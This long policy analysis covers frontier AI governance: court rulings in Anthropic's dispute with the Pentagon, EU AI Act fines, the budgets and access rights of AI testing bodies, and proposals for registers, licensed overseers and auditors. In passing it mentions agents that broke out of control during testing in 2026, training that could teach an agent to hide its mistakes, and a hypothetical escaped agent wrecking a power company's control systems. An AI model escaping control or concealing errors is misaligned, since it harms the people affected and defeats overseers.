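This matters for AI because agencies are applying old laws to a new technology. If the FTC claimed that the ban on unfair business practices allowed it to require safety tests before a model's release, it would have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading of the law, not merely a possible one. Congress can avoid this problem by explicitly giving an agency discretion, such as discretion to decide which models count as frontier models. A court would then check only whether the agency had stayed within the limits of that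 discretion and explained its decision.

Decisions on export controls and national security are harder to challenge. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a company facing an order like the one against Fable 5 would have to rely mainly on the Constitution or show that officials had clearly exceeded their powers. Judges also defer to the government on national security, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much that deference can vary between courts.

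### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

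Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The first, before Judge Rita Lin in California, challenged one designation and the wider bans. The second challenged the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law that sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

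Lin decided for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California went through each ground in turn:

- Authority: the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The designation failed too, because the law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, not open disagreement about a contract.
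- Procedure: Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but nothing in the record showed that he had. The risk assessment also came from the wrong official, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. And the company had no chance to respond before the penalties began.
- Free speech: officials imposed the penalties the day after Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained his refusal. Their own memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

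Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security but found its conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security. Just afterward, a senior official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The judge set aside the designation and approved a permanent injunction against the penalties. The government can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Anthropic lost one argument, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not developed the point enough.

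The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives did not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The judges also rejected the free speech claim and considered any procedural lapses harmless.

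Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which is partly believable because the two statutes are worded differently. But the wording does not explain why one court thought the missing procedure might have changed Hegseth's mind and the other was sure it would not have.

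Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case for the Pentagon, which is that a military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. But the Pentagon could have solved this by switching suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. The majority's reading could also apply to every major developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If that reading stands, a safety restriction can itself be a reason to exclude a company from defence work.

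For now, both rulings apply. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

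### Fines under the EU's AI Act

The EU's courts would have more freedom when reviewing a fine against a frontier developer. The AI Act gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" over such fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount set by the European Commission. The risk of an increase gives a developer some reason to hesitate before appealing.

Their review of other measures is narrower. If the Commission restricted or recalled a model, the judges would check whether it had the legal power to do so, followed the correct procedure and got the facts right. On complex technical questions, they usually intervene only if the Commission has made a clear error. An appeal does not automatically suspend the measure, so the developer would have to ask separately for a temporary stay.

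These cases can last more than a decade. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for anticompetitive conduct, and in 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that the Commission had not proved its case.

### How fast, how expert and how far

Courts can move quickly when asked to stop an official act. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic within three weeks of the company's filing. The Washington court refused to do the same in April. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, quotes the court as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference during a war. The court still heard and decided the whole case in under seven months. Claims for compensation take much longer. Garcia's case lasted 15 months and ended before trial.

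This speed is also available only when judges are blocking government action. American courts rarely order a regulator to open an investigation or enforce a law, because they treat those choices as the regulator's own. Judicial review can therefore protect a developer from government overreach, but it offers the public little help when the government fails to act.

Few judges know much about AI, but this matters less when both sides understand it. In March the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic gave sworn evidence that it had no access to the model once the military had installed it, and the government dropped the claim. A bereaved family suing a developer is in a much weaker position, because the company holds most of the evidence and employs many of the people who could explain it.

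A court's power over foreign defendants depends on where they do business and keep their assets. A California court can hear the Lebanese family's case because OpenAI is based there, though American judges sometimes send foreign claimants back to their own courts. An American would find it much harder to sue a Chinese developer with no American business, and harder still to collect any money awarded. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. China took no part in the case and rejected the judgment.

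If damages cannot repair a harm, a court order is useful only if it comes beforehand. To get an injunction against a future harm, an American claimant has to show that the harm is imminent and would affect them personally. Someone who fears that a training run has a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe shares that fear with everyone else, and a federal court would probably dismiss the case without examining the model. Government lawyers do not always have to show a personal injury, but they would still have to identify a law that the training run was about to break.

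## Do national authorities have the money, staff and access they need?

A judge sees a frontier model only when a dispute brings it into court. To find a danger earlier, a government needs a permanent organisation with at least six things:

- Technical staff who can get a model to show what it is capable of. Most of them could earn far more at the companies they examine.
- Computing power, because an agent may have to work for hours or days before it succeeds at a hard task.
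- Secure facilities, since thieves could otherwise steal an unreleased model, or a list of its weaknesses, from the government instead of the developer.
- Access to models before release, preferably including versions without the usual safeguards.
- Access to internal records, such as training logs and reports of earlier incidents.
- Independence from both the company and the minister, so that neither can bury an unwelcome result.

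Internal records matter because a test result alone can mislead. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that testers used to check only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight. Only a record of every step would show whether it had made a huge mistake along the way. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) adds that outsiders who can only send a model questions cannot tell how much of its good behaviour comes from a filter, or whether the company changed the model after the test.

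### Four authorities compared

The table compares the US testing centre CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services. The last two do not appear to publish separate budgets for frontier AI. The AI Office is part of a larger Commission department, and the Californian office mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters.

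| | Budget | Staff | Legal right of access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus a loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 |
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025/26 | More than 100 technical staff | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Publishes research and a report on trends |
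| AI Office | No separate figure | More than 125 in all roles in 2025 | Can demand information and evaluate models on the EU market | No model evaluation apparently published by early December |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No separate figure | No separate figure | Receives incident reports and risk summaries; cannot test models | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |

The British budget figure comes from the technology department's spending plans, DSIT (2025). The department's annual report, DSIT (2026), gives the staff figure and says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. CAISI received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports an additional $10 million government loan spread over two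 years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

Reports differ on the funding gap between the two institutes, probably because of the loan. The Associated Press says CAISSI gets about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, both figures are about right if the Associated Press leaves out the loan and Transformer includes it.

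The gap is likely to grow. DSIT had planned to cut the British institute's budget to £60 million a year until 2029/30, but AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised it another £120 million in October. Spread over four years, that would raise its planned budget by half. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists a further £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

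Only some of the AI Office's staff do technical work on oversight, because the total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and much of the office's work is promoting the use of AI. The office also pays for outside expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety.

No authority in the table has both strong legal rights and an established laboratory. The AI Office can demand access but is still building its capacity to test. UK AISI has the staff and computing power, but developers can refuse it access. CAISI is in the United States, where most of the developers are, but it has less money than UK AISI and no more legal power.

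### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who also runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since.

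In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior officials there, under the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

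Critics fear that political advisers will alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some force, because CAISI might have had more influence in June if it had been closer to the president. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which rival presidential advisers were fighting over.

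But moving CAISSI to the White House would not bring back the reports. If CAISSI shares its findings only with the president's advisers, Congress and the public cannot know whether the advisers followed the evidence. The White House also cannot raise the centre's regular budget without Congress. A House bill would make the centre harder to close by writing it into law and giving it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

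British ministers could interfere in a similar way. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes UK AISI as a directorate of DSIT, a department that also has to promote economic growth. UK AISI has published more than CAISSI and has better links with the rest of government, but only because recent ministers chose this, and no law requires future ministers to do the same.

### What $10 million buys

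Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported spending of more than $220,000 on computing for all of one model's attempts at 68 mathematics problems. That is over $3,200 per problem. If CAISSI spent its whole regular budget on exercises of that size, it could afford at most 45:

$10,000,000 ÷ $220,000 ≈ 45

Financial Express names five companies whose unreleased models the centre examines. If each company produced three important models a year, and CAISSI ran one such exercise per model on each of hacking, biology and loss of control, it would need 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 exercises a year. It would then have no money left for salaries, laboratories or designing the tests.

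The cost of mathematics tests is only a rough guide to the cost of safety tests. A set of written safety questions is much cheaper to run than a mathematics test, while a simulated attack on a company's network could cost more. Developers may give testers free access, which saves money but lets the company influence how much testing happens. UK AISI warned that cheap evaluations can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

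Staff could well cost more than computing. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year including overheads, 100 specialists would cost $20 million a year, which is the whole sum in the House bill. Kratsios told Congress that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". This might attract people who want to serve for two years, but some of them will expect to return to the companies they have been testing.

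Governments can share the work with private firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI and tested it on about 30 models, which usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous.

The partnership began in February 2025, so its first benchmark took about 20 months. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025. A government that relies on outside firms to write its tests has to keep track of who owns those firms, though Meta's stake doesn't make DualChem a bad test.

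The same problem can arise with computing power. Britain is spending £165 million on a new biosecurity initiative, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits and access. The companies could therefore contribute more than the government.

### Chesterman on who holds power

As Chesterman argues, states keep control of markets and chips while companies make the main decisions about frontier models. The companies also control the infrastructure and expertise that officials would need to question those decisions. So a government that can stop a shipment of chips may not know that a recent training run taught an agent to hide its mistakes.

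Chesterman adds that much of the economy now depends on these companies' success. Officials may therefore hesitate to use their powers, especially if share prices could fall after a strict decision.

The concentration of frontier AI development in a few firms also helps regulators. Ball points out that governments can keep track of so few firms without a massive increase in capacity. This seems right about finding the companies, but understanding their models is harder. Hadfield observes that researchers could buy earlier technologies, such as cars and medical devices, take them apart and test them using published science. Few outsiders can afford to reproduce a frontier model, and companies keep their training methods secret.

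Chesterman describes the present arrangement well, but that doesn't prove governments have to accept it. Companies in other industries once knew more about their own dangers than officials did, and legislatures responded by requiring them to give officials access.

### How nuclear and aviation regulators work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 2,800 staff and a budget of more than $900 million a year, most of which it recovers from the companies it regulates. The US has about 95 operating power reactors, so the budget comes to nearly $10 million per reactor, although some of it pays for other work, such as reviewing new designs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has about $10 million for the entire frontier AI industry.

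A power company cannot run a reactor without the NRC's licence, so it cannot turn inspectors away. The agency normally stations at least two inspectors at each plant and moves them after several years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. Politics can still affect the NRC. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025 without publicly giving a cause.

Even a large and experienced agency can rely too heavily on a company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later criticised the agency for deferring too much to the company. Such deference can become regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen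 without bribery, because officials who depend on a company's engineers for information can start to see problems as the company does.

### Should developers pay?

Charging developers fees would be the quickest way to close the budget gap. If five developers split Obernolte's $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million. That would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 4 per cent for one with $500 million, so a fee proportional to revenue would be fairer.

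The EU already charges large online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. It caps each fee at 0.05 per cent of the provider's worldwide net income, so a platform making a loss can pay nothing. This would be a bad model for frontier AI, because a developer may lose money while building some of the most capable systems. Revenue or computing power would be a better basis for fees.

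A common objection to industry funding is that the regulator will try to please the industry. The risk is much smaller if the law sets the fee and no company can withhold it or pay it to a different regulator instead. An agency that depends on yearly appropriations is also open to pressure, because companies can lobby the politicians who decide its budget.

Fees would not solve the recruitment problem unless the agency could also pay more than the usual government salary. Congress already lets several financial regulators do this.

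### Registering models and agents

Hadfield proposes that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. They would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, which tests they ran and what they know about each model's risks. They could face penalties for false or incomplete answers, but would not have to meet any safety standard.

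Business customers would share responsibility for enforcing the rule, much as employers have to check that a new worker has permission to work. A hospital that bought access to an unregistered model could face a penalty, even if the developer was abroad. The government could also suspend a model's registration, and customers would then have to stop using it. Their software might check the registration each time it called the model, so that a suspension took effect quickly.

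A register records only what developers know and choose to disclose. Penalties make lying riskier, but officials still need enough expertise to spot an implausible answer. Hadfield sees the register as a way to build that expertise, and it would cost much less than testing every model.

A more serious difficulty is that Hadfield's duty starts when a developer wants to deploy a model, whereas the agents that broke out in the summer of 2026 were still in testing or training. A government could require registration before training or internal use, but at that stage there would be no customer to check that the model was registered. The suspension power also wouldn't stop a criminal running a downloaded model, who will ignore the register.

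Hadfield would also register AI agents, so that anyone dealing with one could find the person or company responsible for it. Companies already have to name someone who can receive legal papers on their behalf. A supplier could refuse to sign a contract with an unregistered agent, and a government could revoke the registration of one that broke the law. Registration would be useful in commerce but do little against hacking, since an agent can break into a server without showing that it is registered.

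### Licensed private overseers

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that private firms do much of the detailed regulation. The government would set the required result, for example that a model must not make building a biological weapon easier than existing tools do. It would then license competing overseers to work out the necessary tests and precautions. Every developer would have to hire one of them and follow its rules, and an overseer that failed to deliver the required result could lose its licence.

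Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that passed an overseer's yearly audit would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by people misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball also thinks a developer should probably remain liable if its model escaped from a test and harmed people, so the protection would not stop a claim like the one Hugging Face might bring.

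An overseer that competes for customers has an incentive to be lenient. To counter this, Ball would remove liability protection from all of an overseer's customers if the overseer lost its licence. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax overseer. But the government might hesitate to use this penalty, because it would also hit companies that had done nothing wrong.

Hadfield thinks private overseers are probably no more likely to be captured than public regulators, and perhaps less, because they lose their entire business if the government withdraws their licence and because their fees would let them hire better experts than a public agency can.

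That seems optimistic for frontier AI. If five developers were divided among two or three overseers, losing one customer could cost an overseer a third or more of its income. The government would also have to notice when an overseer was failing. It couldn't do this by counting harms, as it can with car accidents, because that would mean waiting for engineered pandemics to show whose tests were too weak. It would instead need its own experts to judge the tests, so private oversight would reduce the need for public staff but not remove it.

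Ball's shield also has drawbacks. Someone hurt by the misuse of a certified model could no longer sue its developer for ordinary carelessness. If courts turned out to reject most such claims anyway, developers would have little reason to join the scheme. Ball recognises that overseers would have to recruit from the industry they examine. He suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the overseers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff they make up.

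### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. A draft federal bill, which has not passed, would require developers to use a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that it would not force them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The main weakness of outside audits is that auditors may be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and could switch to a more generous agency. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute. Developers might object to showing their secrets to a firm they do not trust, so the auditors would need strict confidentiality rules and good security.

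Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. They can watch a training run as it happens and read the logs the same day. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The Associated Press points out that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, wonders what role government testing would have left if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer would be to place government evaluators inside the companies under rules like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, with fixed terms and a duty to report to the regulator.

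Stationing four inspectors at each of five developers would take 20 people and cost about $4 million a year at $200,000 each. CAISSI could pay for that from its present budget if it cut other work, but it has no legal right to send inspectors.

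## What happens when national rules differ?

A company that sells a frontier model worldwide answers to several authorities at once, under laws that different legislatures wrote for different reasons. The rules can interact in four ways:

- Convergence: governments arrive at similar duties. This is likely when legislators listen to the same experts and companies, and when the duties cost those companies little.
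- Export: companies apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere, or other legislatures copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". It needs a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily move, and a product that is expensive to split into regional versions.
- Competition to be laxer: governments weaken their rules to attract or keep an industry. This is likely when companies can move the activity cheaply and much of the harm would fall on other countries.
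- Direct conflict: a company cannot obey one law without breaking another. Different levels of strictness are not enough, because the company can usually follow the stricter rule.

### Nine frameworks compared

The best evidence of convergence comes from CSIS, which compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the 2024 Seoul commitments and a legislative proposal from Anthropic. In all nine, developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the dangers of their models and reduce the dangers they find. Every framework except Anthropic's also includes security measures such as protecting model weights.

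This agreement is less impressive than it looks. Only three of the nine are statutes (those of California, New York and Illinois). Three more are bills, one of which Newsom vetoed, while the other two were still before the legislatures of Michigan and Massachusetts. The remaining three are voluntary, although following the EU's code is a way to comply with a binding law. The comparison also leaves out China. The four measures are therefore mostly things Western developers were already willing to do.

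The frameworks differ much more in what they cover. SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. The EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American bills leave out.

The rules also differ in their computing thresholds. The EU's heaviest duties apply above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the American state laws apply above 10<sup>26</sup>. Using Epoch AI estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the two, so the EU's duties would reach about 18 models and the state laws only three. The count is probably too low, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. All three of the largest models come from OpenAI and xAI, and it is hard to believe that Google and Anthropic had never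 trained one that large.

### Did Europe export its rules?

*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the usual case for a Brussels effect, that the EU's market size and enforceable standards set norms that companies worldwide must increasingly follow. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, similarly expected that only a few powerful countries could regulate the big developers, while many others could still regulate how people use the models.

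CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the similarities between the frontier laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the computing threshold that most state bills use, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark for their own threshold. Some of the same people were also involved on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the code's transparency chapter and the report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. CSIS calls this "coevolution", which seems more accurate than saying the EU exported its rules, though the EU may still have had some influence.

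Whether companies apply European rules elsewhere depends largely on whether they can offer different versions of a product in different places. Legal terms are easy to vary. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI has a separate European privacy policy, Anthropic has a section for Brazil and Meta has a supplement for Britain. Features such as image editing are also fairly easy to switch off by country.

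Training is much harder to split by region, because a developer would have to pay for a second run to make a European version. If the EU's rules lead a developer to remove dangerous biology papers from its training data, customers everywhere get the changed model. Anyone in the world can also read the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, reported finding 39 summaries and estimated that about 20 more should exist. The Brussels effect is therefore most plausible for duties that change the model itself or make information public, provided that companies comply.

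### Products that Europe received late

Developers have sometimes kept products out of Europe or released them there late. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7 per cent in Britain. Meta's rate in the EU was the highest, at about 26 per cent.

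GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially for training on personal data and for products that handle images, sound or video. Britain has broadly similar data protection law but had fewer delays, probably because EU regulators enforced their rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models.

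These results need some caution because the study relies on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready. The study also has not been formally peer reviewed. The delays it found usually did not seriously limit access to the best models. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, but European developers could build on it from the start. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or Britain late.

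In September, Apple launched a new version of Siri, including in Britain, but withheld it from China and from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that Apple did not disclose its exact reasons. The Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to open parts of its phone and tablet software to competitors, seems a more likely cause than the AI Act's safety rules. By October, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots were also largely unavailable in the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026).

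OpenAI changed ChatGPT to satisfy one country's regulator in spring 2023. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The service returned with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

### Have developers moved to avoid a rule?

Withholding a product is not regulatory arbitrage, because the company gives up the business that the rule would have covered. There does not seem to be a documented case of a frontier developer moving a training run abroad to avoid a safety law.

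Moving to a country with looser rules would achieve little for a developer that still sold its model in the EU and New York, because their laws would still apply. Developers also need electricity, chips and engineers, which are harder to find than lenient rules.

Companies can avoid a national law more easily when it depends on where training happens. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images dropped its main copyright claim over training from its British lawsuit against Stability AI because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Nobody showed that Stability had trained elsewhere to avoid British law, but another company could train abroad for that reason.

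Companies can also influence which regulator supervises them. EU data protection law gives the leading role to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. According to the news site ActuIA, a Rome court overturned the fine in early 2026 because Ireland's regulator had already become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024. A company could use the same rule to get a gentler regulator, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for choosing Dublin.

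Threats to leave are more common than departures. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Keith reports Schruers's warning that some services might withdraw from American states with strict rules, but that is also a prediction. Legislators should give such statements much less weight than a product that is missing from the market.

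### Competition to be laxer

Governments may relax their rules because they fear that companies will move, even if none do. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* linked the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems to pressure from business and a wish to stay competitive, particularly with the United States. In November 2025, President Trump argued that China would "easily catch us" without a single federal standard, according to CFO Dive.

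Trade groups supply some of the evidence for these fears. Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, described a survey by The App Association in which nearly 60 per cent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 per cent of small American ones. This suggests a real difference, but many American companies also reported delays, even though the US has no general AI law. Few of the companies surveyed could have been training frontier models.

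Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that American states passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation. A simple race to the bottom would not predict this, although industry pressure has kept the laws modest. New York weakened its frontier law until it resembled California's SB 53, which CSIS suspects had become a template that other states found hard to exceed. But Illinois then exceeded it by requiring audits.

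### When one law forbids what another requires

Direct conflict is rare because most rules apply only within the country that makes them. A company can censor a chatbot in China and leave it uncensored in France. Conflicts arise when a government's order also covers what the company does abroad.

In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with an exception for legal claims, so the two duties may have been compatible. OpenAI had to work under that uncertainty until the court ended the general order a few months later.

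An export directive like the one against Anthropic in June could cause a sharper conflict. If the AI Office demanded access to the restricted model for an evaluation, the developer could face American penalties for agreeing and a European fine for refusing. A licence for the European evaluators would solve the problem, but only the US government could grant it.

### One model, three rulebooks

Most differences between national rules are less dramatic. Suppose a Californian developer with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and releases it in California, New York and the EU in March 2027. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice. A month later, an agent built on the model escapes its operator's control and wrecks the control systems of a German power company.

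| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | No notice | No notice | Notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Safety framework | Publish | Publish | Send to the AI Office |
| At release | Publish a report on the model | Publish a report on the model | Send a model report to the AI Office; publish a summary of training data |
| Other regular filings | Summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Updates to the framework and model report |
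| Power company's systems wrecked, nobody hurt, damage below $1 billion | Probably no report | Probably no report | 2 days |
| Loss of control causes a death | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Lives in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

The developer can prepare most of the documents once. A framework that covers the EU's longer list of risks will also contain what the two states require. The developer can send the full version to the AI Office and publish a redacted one for the states. The testing requirements also overlap, but the EU's code, unlike the state laws, calls for outside evaluators. It makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if the developer cannot find suitable experts.

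Reporting incidents is more difficult because no jurisdiction is strictest in every case, so the company cannot follow just one law. Europe has the shortest deadline for damaged infrastructure, but New York has the shortest for a death. The practical solution is to investigate every serious incident immediately and report it everywhere within the shortest deadline that might apply. This would not cost much for a company with $5 billion in revenue. It is harder to decide within two days whether the event meets a legal definition, when engineers may still be trying to understand it.

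Record-keeping rules also differ. CSIS found that developers generally have to keep compliance documents for the life of the model plus five years, compared with ten years in the EU. A company can meet both rules by keeping everything for the longer period, but it would still have to file separately with each authority unless the authorities agreed to recognise one another's reports.

### The $600 billion estimate

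CCIA, which according to CFO Dive lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, says the cost of differing rules is enormous. Its president, Schruers, opposes a patchwork of state laws. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated how much the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state laws on AI.

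The smaller part of the estimate concerns government contracts. Wagener expects Washington to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He takes a survey finding by CCIA that AI makes workers who use it 15 per cent more productive, and supposes that preemption would raise adoption by 20 per cent:

$1.3 trillion × 0.15 × 0.20 = $39 billion

The larger part is tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, had estimated that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. Wagener spreads this gain over the decade, which adds up to about $3.24 trillion, and applies the usual federal share of GDP:

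$3.24 trillion × 0.173 ≈ $561 billion

Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, not of preemption, but Wagener's table attributes the whole gain to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. In his text, he claims only that adoption would "likely slow significantly". If preemption accounted for a fifth of the gain, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. A fifth would also be a guess, because Wagener does not measure how much state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast likewise points out that the figure is based on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

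Wagener's estimate depends heavily on his assumptions. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the benefit at up to $269 billion, assuming a larger productivity gain of 25 per cent but a much smaller effect on GDP. The later estimate is better in one respect, because it lets the economic gains build up from year to year. But in both, he credits preemption with the whole economic benefit of AI.

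The estimate also counts every kind of state AI law. States enacted 131 of them in 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes, so the estimate is almost useless for judging the cost of three laws that apply to a handful of large developers. It does not subtract any harm the laws might prevent.

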